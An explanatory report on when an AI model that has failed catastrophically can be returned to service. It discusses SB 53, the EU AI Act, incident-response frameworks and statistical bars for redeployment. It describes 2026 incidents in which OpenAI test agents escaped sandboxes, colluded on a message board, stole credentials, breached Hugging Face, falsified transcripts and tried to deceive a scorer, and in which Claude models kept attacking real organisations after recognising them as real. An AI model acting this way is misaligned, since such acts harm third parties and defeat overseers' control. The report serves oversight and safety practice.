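# Re-deploying or Retiring an AI Model After a Catastrophic Failure

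## What counts as a catastrophic failure, and what choices follow it

When an AI model causes or nearly causes grave harm, the company that built it has to decide what to do with it. The company can limit the model's use, go back to an older version, take the model offline while engineers look for the cause, or retire it for good. Taking the model offline leads to a further decision about whether it may come back, on what conditions, and with whose agreement. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had procedures for returning a product to service after an accident, but AI has very few.

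Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which take actions such as running code, opening websites and logging in to services, as well as answering questions. The most capable models are called frontier models.

A catastrophic failure is an event in which a model causes mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, or behaves in a way that would have done so under slightly different circumstances. The second kind of event is a near miss.

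### Where the law puts the threshold

The billion-dollar figure comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The act's full text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

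The model must also have been doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a model that committed ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would not qualify. The losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold.

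The European Union's AI Act has a much lower one. Its term is "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines, in the text as it stood in May 2026, as a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
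- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death counts as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act. Lesser harms can also count, because the Commission's draft guidance includes temporary impairment of a bodily function in serious harm to health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But a serious incident is a trigger for reporting and doesn't define a catastrophe. The Act's closest term for that is "systemic risk", which it defines without a numerical threshold for harm.

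Some researchers set a much higher bar than either law. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, uses "catastrophic" to mean something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The word can therefore cover anything from 51 injured people upwards, so a rule such as "a model that has failed catastrophically needs outside approval to return" would apply in very different cases depending on whose definition it used. California's figures have the practical advantage that someone could check them after the event.

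### Near misses, and why 2026 produced them

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how an incident develops. It starts with a hazard, a flaw in the system that does nothing by itself. Once the hazard is exposed to the outside world, harm becomes possible. The result is either a harm event or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. They add that as of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident.

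The incidents of 2026 were near misses by the thresholds for catastrophe. In the best known, OpenAI models being tested internally broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a harm event on Wei and Heim's scale because the models breached another company's systems. But nobody died, and no known loss came close to a billion dollars.

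SB 53 does require developers to report one kind of near miss. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that must be reported, and three of them require death, injury or the catastrophic harm itself. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law still did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now calls the narrowing a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,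 2026).

People disagree about how close these near misses came to catastrophe. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes a statement in which Wiener and two fellow legislators called the intrusion a "warning shot" and saw a threat to essential systems. The commentary blog *Profitable Panic* argues that each of the year's incidents turns out to be less serious on inspection. One of its examples is an Anthropic model that sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website, where a spam filter caught it.

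The blog is right about the tip. Without the spam filter, it would probably have wasted some police time, which is not a near miss for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face case is harder. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and the same skills might have killed people if used against a hospital network. But the agents attacked Hugging Face because it held information that would help them cheat on the test. They had no such reason to attack a hospital, so it would perhaps have taken more than a slight change of circumstances for them to do so. It still seems right to count the intrusion as a near miss, because the ability to break in and the tendency to leave the test environment would both carry over to other targets. This is a judgement, though, and a developer judging its own model has an interest in deciding that the intrusion was not a near miss.

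### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The system is the model together with its tools, permissions, filters, monitoring and the environment it runs in. The same weights can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. SB 53 partly reflects this distinction by excluding harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

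Commentators on the Hugging Face intrusion disagreed about this. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, according to its statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" and pointed to faulty reward functions, the tools developers give models, and the known limits of sandboxes (isolated environments for running risky software). In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) blamed a series of company decisions about what to build, how to test it and which safeguards to leave off.

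If they are right, much of the repair lies outside the weights, in a tighter sandbox, narrower permissions and a better-designed test. But the weights could still be at fault. A faulty reward function, the scoring rule that shapes a model during training, may have taught the model to treat barriers as obstacles to a high score. A better sandbox would then contain the habit without removing it. Investigators therefore have to work out which part failed before anyone can judge a repair. Permission to redeploy also has to cover a specific combination of weights and system, because evidence about a model with no internet access proves little about the same model with a browser and passwords.

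### Internal and public deployment

A company uses its models for research, testing and writing code long before it sells them. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released beyond it. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties and covers internal use separately. Large developers must publish a framework that addresses, among other things, the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months.

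SB 53 contains no procedure for bringing back a withdrawn model, but it requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in the report. A retrained model might well qualify, although the developer's own framework determines what counts as substantial. Restarting the same model internally requires no such report. The European definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar gap because it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

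The Hugging Face intrusion began in internal testing. A company could withdraw a model from every customer and still run a version with weaker safeguards on its own servers, so when it decides to withdraw a model or return it to service, it has to state whether the decision covers customer use, internal use, or both.

### The range of responses

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups.

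| Response | What the developer can do | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only an approved list | The full model, for fewer people |
| Limit volume | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | The full model, at a slower rate |
| Restrict features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, limit its autonomy, stop customers from retraining it, train away a dangerous ability | A weaker or more closely filtered model |
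| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools, offer only narrow versions | The model for ordinary tasks |
| Shut down | Remove it from the market, cut the power, bar its return until an independent review approves, or destroy it | Nothing, or an earlier version |

Developers can combine these options. A company might keep a model running for emergency services while cutting off everyone else, or let outside auditors retrain a model that the public cannot use. Most of the options change the system and leave the model's weights alone. Even training meant to remove a dangerous ability may leave it in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique in which people's ratings guide the training, moves a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

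Rollback, replacing a model with an earlier version, is attractive because customers keep a service, but it only works if the earlier version lacks the fault. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. The company shuts it down, cancels planned training runs, and refuses to bring back any older model until it knows whether older models would do the same.

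Full withdrawal is the surest way to stop the harm, but it also disrupts customers the most. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Few other products depended on either model. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies have built into their operations could itself endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance. They also want exceptions in service contracts, so that uptime guarantees do not push a company into returning a dangerous model early.

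A company may later re-deploy a model it has withdrawn, but decommissioning ends the model's use permanently, whether the company stores the weights securely or deletes them.

### Four stages, with the last one thin

The same framework arranges the work in four stages, adapted from a US government guide to computer security incidents.

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, arranges fallbacks and writes down who has the authority to act. One example of a trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The response would be an emergency meeting and a decision to move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of model.
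2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch for the triggers and sort real incidents from harmless activity and false alarms.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage, and then tries to fix the root cause. Containment can be as quick as disabling an account. A fix may take long testing, partly to make sure that it has not created new faults.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer decides whether to repair the model and restore service, informs customers, and reviews why its earlier precautions missed the problem.

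Companies were slow to adopt even the earlier stages. At the end of 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) found no detailed, actionable plan for post-release incidents in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing during recovery, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (people who try to make the system fail). They want "an extremely high bar" for returning a model demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. If no fix is good enough, they say, the developer should decommission the model or work with government and the rest of the industry on a joint response. But they don't specify how high that bar is, and they list the main questions as unresolved: what to require before a model returns, what part third parties should play in judging the fix, and what to do when a company does not expect to be able to remove a risk for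 a long time.

The framework covers only models that customers use through a developer's own servers. It leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall those. It is also written for models already on the market. When an incident happens in internal testing, there are no customers to block, so limits on users and volume do little, and the measures that matter are those on tools, autonomy and power.

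The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses redeployment more directly. The Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework covers deactivating AI systems whose behaviour does not match their intended use (item 2.4 of *Manage*, the part on responding to risks). Deactivation may be necessary when, for instance, the risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce them. NIST then suggests preserving materials for forensic and legal review, analysing the root cause, and setting criteria for redeploying updated components. Components that cannot meet the criteria should be decommissioned and preserved. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, describe decommissioning as including destroying data and equipment, which would destroy evidence.

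NIST wants organisations to set criteria and to act when those criteria are not met. It does not supply the criteria, so a company that set itself an easy test would still be following the advice. The Playbook is also voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

### The order of the decisions

The developer first has to stop the model and find out whether the fault lies in the weights, the system or both. The next step is to set a standard for redeployment. This should happen before anyone sees how the repaired model performs, or the company can fit the standard to the results. Older industries offer examples of such standards. Testers then try to make the repaired model fail, and outsiders check their work and say whether they agree. If the evidence holds up, the developer makes the case for a specific use and brings the model back in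 stages, able to stop it again. If it doesn't, the developer decommissions the model. If other companies' models share the fault, retiring one model doesn't remove the danger, and one company can no longer make the decision alone.

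## Stopping the model and finding out what failed

The developer first has to stop every copy of the model that could repeat the failure. In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to do this after the alert that led it to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The intrusion was over by then. OpenAI had also missed a chance to prevent it. On 5 July it caught its agents breaking into an internal service, fixed what it thought was the cause, and restarted the tests two days later.

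### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to get out to the internet and to communicate with each other.

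OpenAI set out the sequence in its technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving each other messages on the package service. |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time. |
| 26–27 June | Agents under test gain administrator rights on the service. An alert goes off, and on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop. |
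| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks the service out. OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys, break in, and copy private data and code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin. |
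| 19–21 July | After a further alert, OpenAI stops the tests, connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then the public. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports how many agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

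Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public.

### Stopping the model without losing the evidence

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and read 956 stored passwords and keys belonging to OpenAI. The company had completely blocked the test by the next day. It reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had overlooked.

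The decision on 27 June to let the run continue was worse than any of these delays, because staff had already correctly worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This seems right for internal tests, where a needless stop wastes some computing time but doesn't interrupt service for any customer.

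Stopping a system can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July, the agents' messages disappeared from the live version. OpenAI kept the old storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Their copy of the later message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained powers that probably let them delete messages. They think it unlikely that agents deleted any, but could not rule it out.

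The agents also developed ways to falsify the transcripts of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases that the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. In either case, logs need to go somewhere the model cannot write to, and someone has to copy them before the rebuilding starts.

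Investigators also need the exact version of the model, because without it they cannot test whether the behaviour comes back when they change one condition. OpenAI encrypted the research model's weights and moved them to restricted storage. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Running the preserved weights on a sealed machine would have kept the model contained while letting investigators continue their experiments.

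Other models also need checking, because they may share the failed model's training, tools or environment. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator rights using keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package service. If OpenAI had only retired the research model, the keys and code would still have been there for the next model to use.

### Earlier cases and the people affected

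The next step is to search old records for the same behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the records of millions of training and test runs and found that agents had written unauthorised files to the package service as early as April. It also found that agents in an unrelated run had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion.

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected. Spot checks are not enough for failures this rare, because a reviewer who read a random thousand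 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding even one.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them. Neither had noticed anything, so they might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't told them.

Notification can also help the investigation. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about Hugging Face credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

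After a search of 141,006 runs, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident. This gives companies an incentive to search less, because they would then have less to report.

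### Three kinds of cause

Investigators can sort what they find into environment faults, safeguard failures and the model's own tendencies. A serious incident will often involve all three, and each needs a different repair.

An environment fault gives the model an opening it should not have. In the OpenAI case, the package service had flaws, and many workloads shared one set of credentials. Many of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't pass a task in the intended way looked for another. Engineers can repair the environment by closing the openings, narrowing the permissions and removing the broken tasks. These repairs are fairly quick to make and easy to check, but they protect only the environment in which they are made.

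In a safeguard failure, something that should have caught or blocked the action did not. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its hacking filters, and it was not monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in most research runs. When an alert did go off in June, people let the run continue. Repairing this kind of failure requires more monitoring and clearer rules about who must act on an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but engineers can easily build a monitor that catches an attack they already know about, and the next attack may look different.

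OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software surrounding its models in commercial use cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company does not name the model it tested, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks when tens of thousands of agents are running.

A model's tendency is its disposition to take the harmful route when one is available. OpenAI traced this to training. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to access the original and copied it. The training process rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they should not have touched, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them rose sharply. The agents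 that built the new message board on 8 July had also trained during the weeks when the old one existed, so deleting the old board could not remove behaviour that training had already reinforced.

To deal with a tendency, the developer has to retrain the model or stop using it. This is the hardest repair to verify, because the behaviour may return in a setting that nobody has tested. Other models trained in the same way may have the tendency too.

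### What the agents were trying to do

An early account of the intrusion, published by Fortune (2026) at the end of July, reported that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report gives the same aim but calls the behavior cheating.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

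The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. AI agents did this sorting, and the investigators had little time to check it. They also think the two motives often overlapped. The motive still matters for the repair, because hiding the answers better might be enough if the agents only wanted answers, but a model that was trying to defeat the check on its work may try to deceive whatever checks it next. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering their transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The investigators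 called this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive".

Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. But such concerns very rarely led an agent to stop.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The review therefore did not test OpenAI's account of the training cause. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.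 They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them.

### Why "misconfiguration" rarely settles the matter

Anthropic had a stronger case for blaming the environment. Its instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. After a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, the machines were online anyway. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.)

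This is a fair account of how the models got out, but it does not explain what they did next. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.

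The same misunderstanding made all three cases possible, yet one model stopped and two did not. Some of that difference probably comes from the models, but the tasks also differed, and Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. But Anthropic later reported two faults in the models' reasoning, according to The Next Web. They were biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means continuing a task despite the harm it could do.

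The Next Web sees a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built the test environments in all four incidents. That is a good reason to repair those environments, but repairing them would not make the model less reckless. One way to separate the two causes is to ask what a careful person would have done with the same instructions and open connection. Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number, and then the money to pay for one, so that it could open an email account and publish its package. Anthropic accepts that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. If a careful person would have stopped, the misconfiguration is only part of the cause.

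### How a cause gets closed too early

This happened in OpenAI's repair of 5 to 7 July. Responders found that agents had used a flaw to take over the package service. They blocked the flaw, removed the shared credentials, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing. Their explanation was correct and the fix worked against that flaw, but within about a day the agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service.

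One team at OpenAI had already seen agents using a message board in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance, so they repaired a server when they should also have been asking why the agents were working together to break out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company's own report described several warnings that were missed or not acted on.

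The August explanation may also have been too narrow. OpenAI called the intrusion an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own evidence fits this poorly. As early as 8 May, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not reach the linked files it needed to finish, and tried to break through the package service to get them. Impossible tasks come up regularly in large training runs, and OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and collaborate.

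Researchers later said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the public record of what the agents did is still incomplete.

### What a finished investigation must contain

According to a summary in The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators of such failures ask which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repair would deal with the root cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

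The cases of 2026 suggest a minimum that a developer should have in hand before anyone discusses re-deployment:

- the exact weights and system configuration, preserved in a form that investigators can run safely
- a timeline from the earliest known sign of the behaviour, with the gaps in the logs marked and any tampering described
- the results of a search through past activity, including which records it covered and how well the method finds cases that are already known
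- a list of everyone harmed or exposed, with the date on which the developer told them
- a separate finding on the environment, the safeguards and the model's tendencies, with evidence even where the answer is that nothing was wrong
- a list of other models that share the training, tools or environment, and what checks on them found
- an explanation of why the model used the opening, supported by experiments on the preserved version where these can be done safely

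Some of these points may stay unresolved, particularly the last, and the developer should then assume the less convenient answer. If nobody can tell whether the model tends to break out, anyone proposing to redeploy it has to assume that it does.

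## How high the bar for return should be

A developer that assumes the fault is still there should want far more evidence before changing its mind than it wanted before the model's first release.

### A failure changes the starting odds

Suppose a developer has a test that catches 90% of faulty models and never fails a sound one. The developer tests a new model and a repaired model, and both pass. Before the test, the new model had a 5% chance of having a dangerous fault, and the repaired model had a 50% chance of still having one. (These numbers are invented.)

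Suppose a test passes every sound model and one in ten faulty ones. If 50 of 1,000 models like the new one are faulty, 5 of them pass along with 950 sound models, so about 0.5% of the models that pass are faulty. If 500 of 1,000 models like the repaired one are faulty, 50 of them pass along with 500 sound models, so about 9% of the models that pass are faulty. A repaired model that passes is therefore about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as a new one that passes.

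The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the test and *m* is the share of faults that the test misses, then:

chance of a fault after a pass = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

For the repaired model to reach 0.5%, *m* has to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. To be as sure of the repaired model as it was of the new one, the developer needs a test about 19 times less likely to miss a fault.

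Before a first release, a developer can estimate the chance of a fault only from how often similar models have turned out to be faulty. After a failure, it knows that this model had a fault, but not whether the repair removed it. The record of repairs so far is poor. OpenAI's fix of July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for about a day. In September, another of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second model used a different opening, so this wasn't strictly the same repair failing twice, and two episodes are too few to give a rate. The chance that a fault remains after a repair may be lower than 50%, but a developer that claimed it was only 5% would need to justify that figure.

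Running more tests improves the odds, but only to a point, because different tests usually miss some of the same faults. If their misses were unrelated, two tests that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. But a model that can tell when it is being tested, for example, might behave well in all of them. If 4% of faults escape every test the developer has, repeating the tests won't bring the miss rate below 4%, and the chance that the repaired model is faulty will stay near 4% too.

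Each time a developer adjusts a model that failed and tests it again, the chance that a faulty model will pass by luck increases. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing each test and the adjustments do nothing, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. The developer therefore has to report every attempt, and a pass on the seventh should count for much less than a pass on the first.

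### What a clean record can prove

So far we have treated the test as a black box with a known miss rate. In practice, much of the testing is running the model on many tasks and counting the failures. If there are none, how low can we conclude the failure rate is?

Suppose that the model fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks and that the tasks are independent. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians working at 95% confidence rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the highest value left is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

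After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks. But a popular model might do a million tasks a day, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean runs. If the developer changed the model's weights during testing, it would have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

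The incidents of 2026 show how many test runs a repaired model might need. In Anthropic's first search, about one test run in 23,500 involved a break-in. To show that a repaired model did better than that, Anthropic would need about 70,500 clean runs under the same conditions, and about 705,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Those conditions would include a live route to other people's computers, which nobody should give to a model under suspicion. Testers have to use a simulation instead, which the model might recognize.

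The independence assumption is also a problem. OpenAI's agents shared a message board in July, so the others could use what one agent learned. In some ways, 3,000 agents in contact with each other are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem in programs on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls, where the tolerable failure rate may be around one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show that rate, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. The paper also considers a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system combines their outputs by vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently,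 and Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish that independence without the same infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. On their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *s* clean hours at about *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is 50% when *s* equals *t*. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean runs give roughly even odds that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a model doing a million tasks a day would complete that many in just over four minutes.

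Confidence that a system will run without failing for much longer than it was tested has to come from evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered the main sources of such evidence, including good design methods, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof, and found that none could support the reliability claims that aircraft software needs. A developer whose model has just failed is in a worse position, because the failure has reduced whatever confidence the developer had before.

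Testing can still show, over a few thousand runs, that a common failure has become uncommon, and a single break-out during testing is enough to show that the model isn't ready to return. But a clean test record cannot show that a rare catastrophe has become rare enough, and how rare it needs to be depends on what is at stake.

### Whose losses count

Suppose, again with invented figures, that returning a model to use would bring $2 billion in benefits and that a second failure would do $1 trillion of damage. Return is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a second failure is below 0.2%, because at 0.2% the expected damage is $2 billion, which equals the benefits.

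Now suppose that the company would collect the whole benefit but bear only $50 billion of the loss, because it can't pay out more than it owns. If it counted only its own gains and losses, even a careful and honest company could accept a 4% chance of catastrophe, which is 20 times the limit for society as a whole.

The repaired model from the earlier example had a 9% chance of still being faulty after it passed its test. If one faulty model in ten caused a catastrophe, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.9%, which is more than four times what society should accept but less than a quarter of what the company would. To meet society's limit, the developer would need a test that missed only about 2% of faults, while a test that missed two-thirds of them would meet the company's.

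Lawsuits can make the developer bear some of the loss. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a court can't collect $1 trillion from a company that doesn't have it. This is the main reason a developer's own judgement of acceptable risk isn't enough, however careful the developer is.

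The benefit in the calculation also has to be the gain over the next best option, because counting all the revenue from the returning model sets the bar too low. A company that has withdrawn its newest model will often have an older one running in its place. If the older model supplies 90% of the $2 billion, returning the newer one adds only $200 million, and the acceptable chance of catastrophe drops to 0.02%.

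A developer can also reduce the possible loss. Suppose returning the model without internet access or passwords cuts the benefit to $500 million and the worst plausible loss to $10 billion. The acceptable chance of catastrophe then rises to 5%, and testers have some hope of showing that the actual chance is no higher. I expect this to be the more promising route in most cases, because engineers can confirm that a model has no network connection much more easily than they can confirm that it has no harmful tendency.

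These calculations are limited because nobody can estimate a trillion-dollar loss precisely, and because using averages treats mass death as just a large financial loss. Where the loss would be irreversible, there is a good case for setting a higher bar than the average suggests. The ratio between the company's limit and society's is the total loss divided by the company's share of it, and doesn't depend on such refinements.

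### What developers' frameworks require

The main AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The clearest rule on return in any of these frameworks comes from a superseded version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The rule applied when a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place at once. If temporary measures were also inadequate, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one. The original model could return once it met the higher standard of safeguards.

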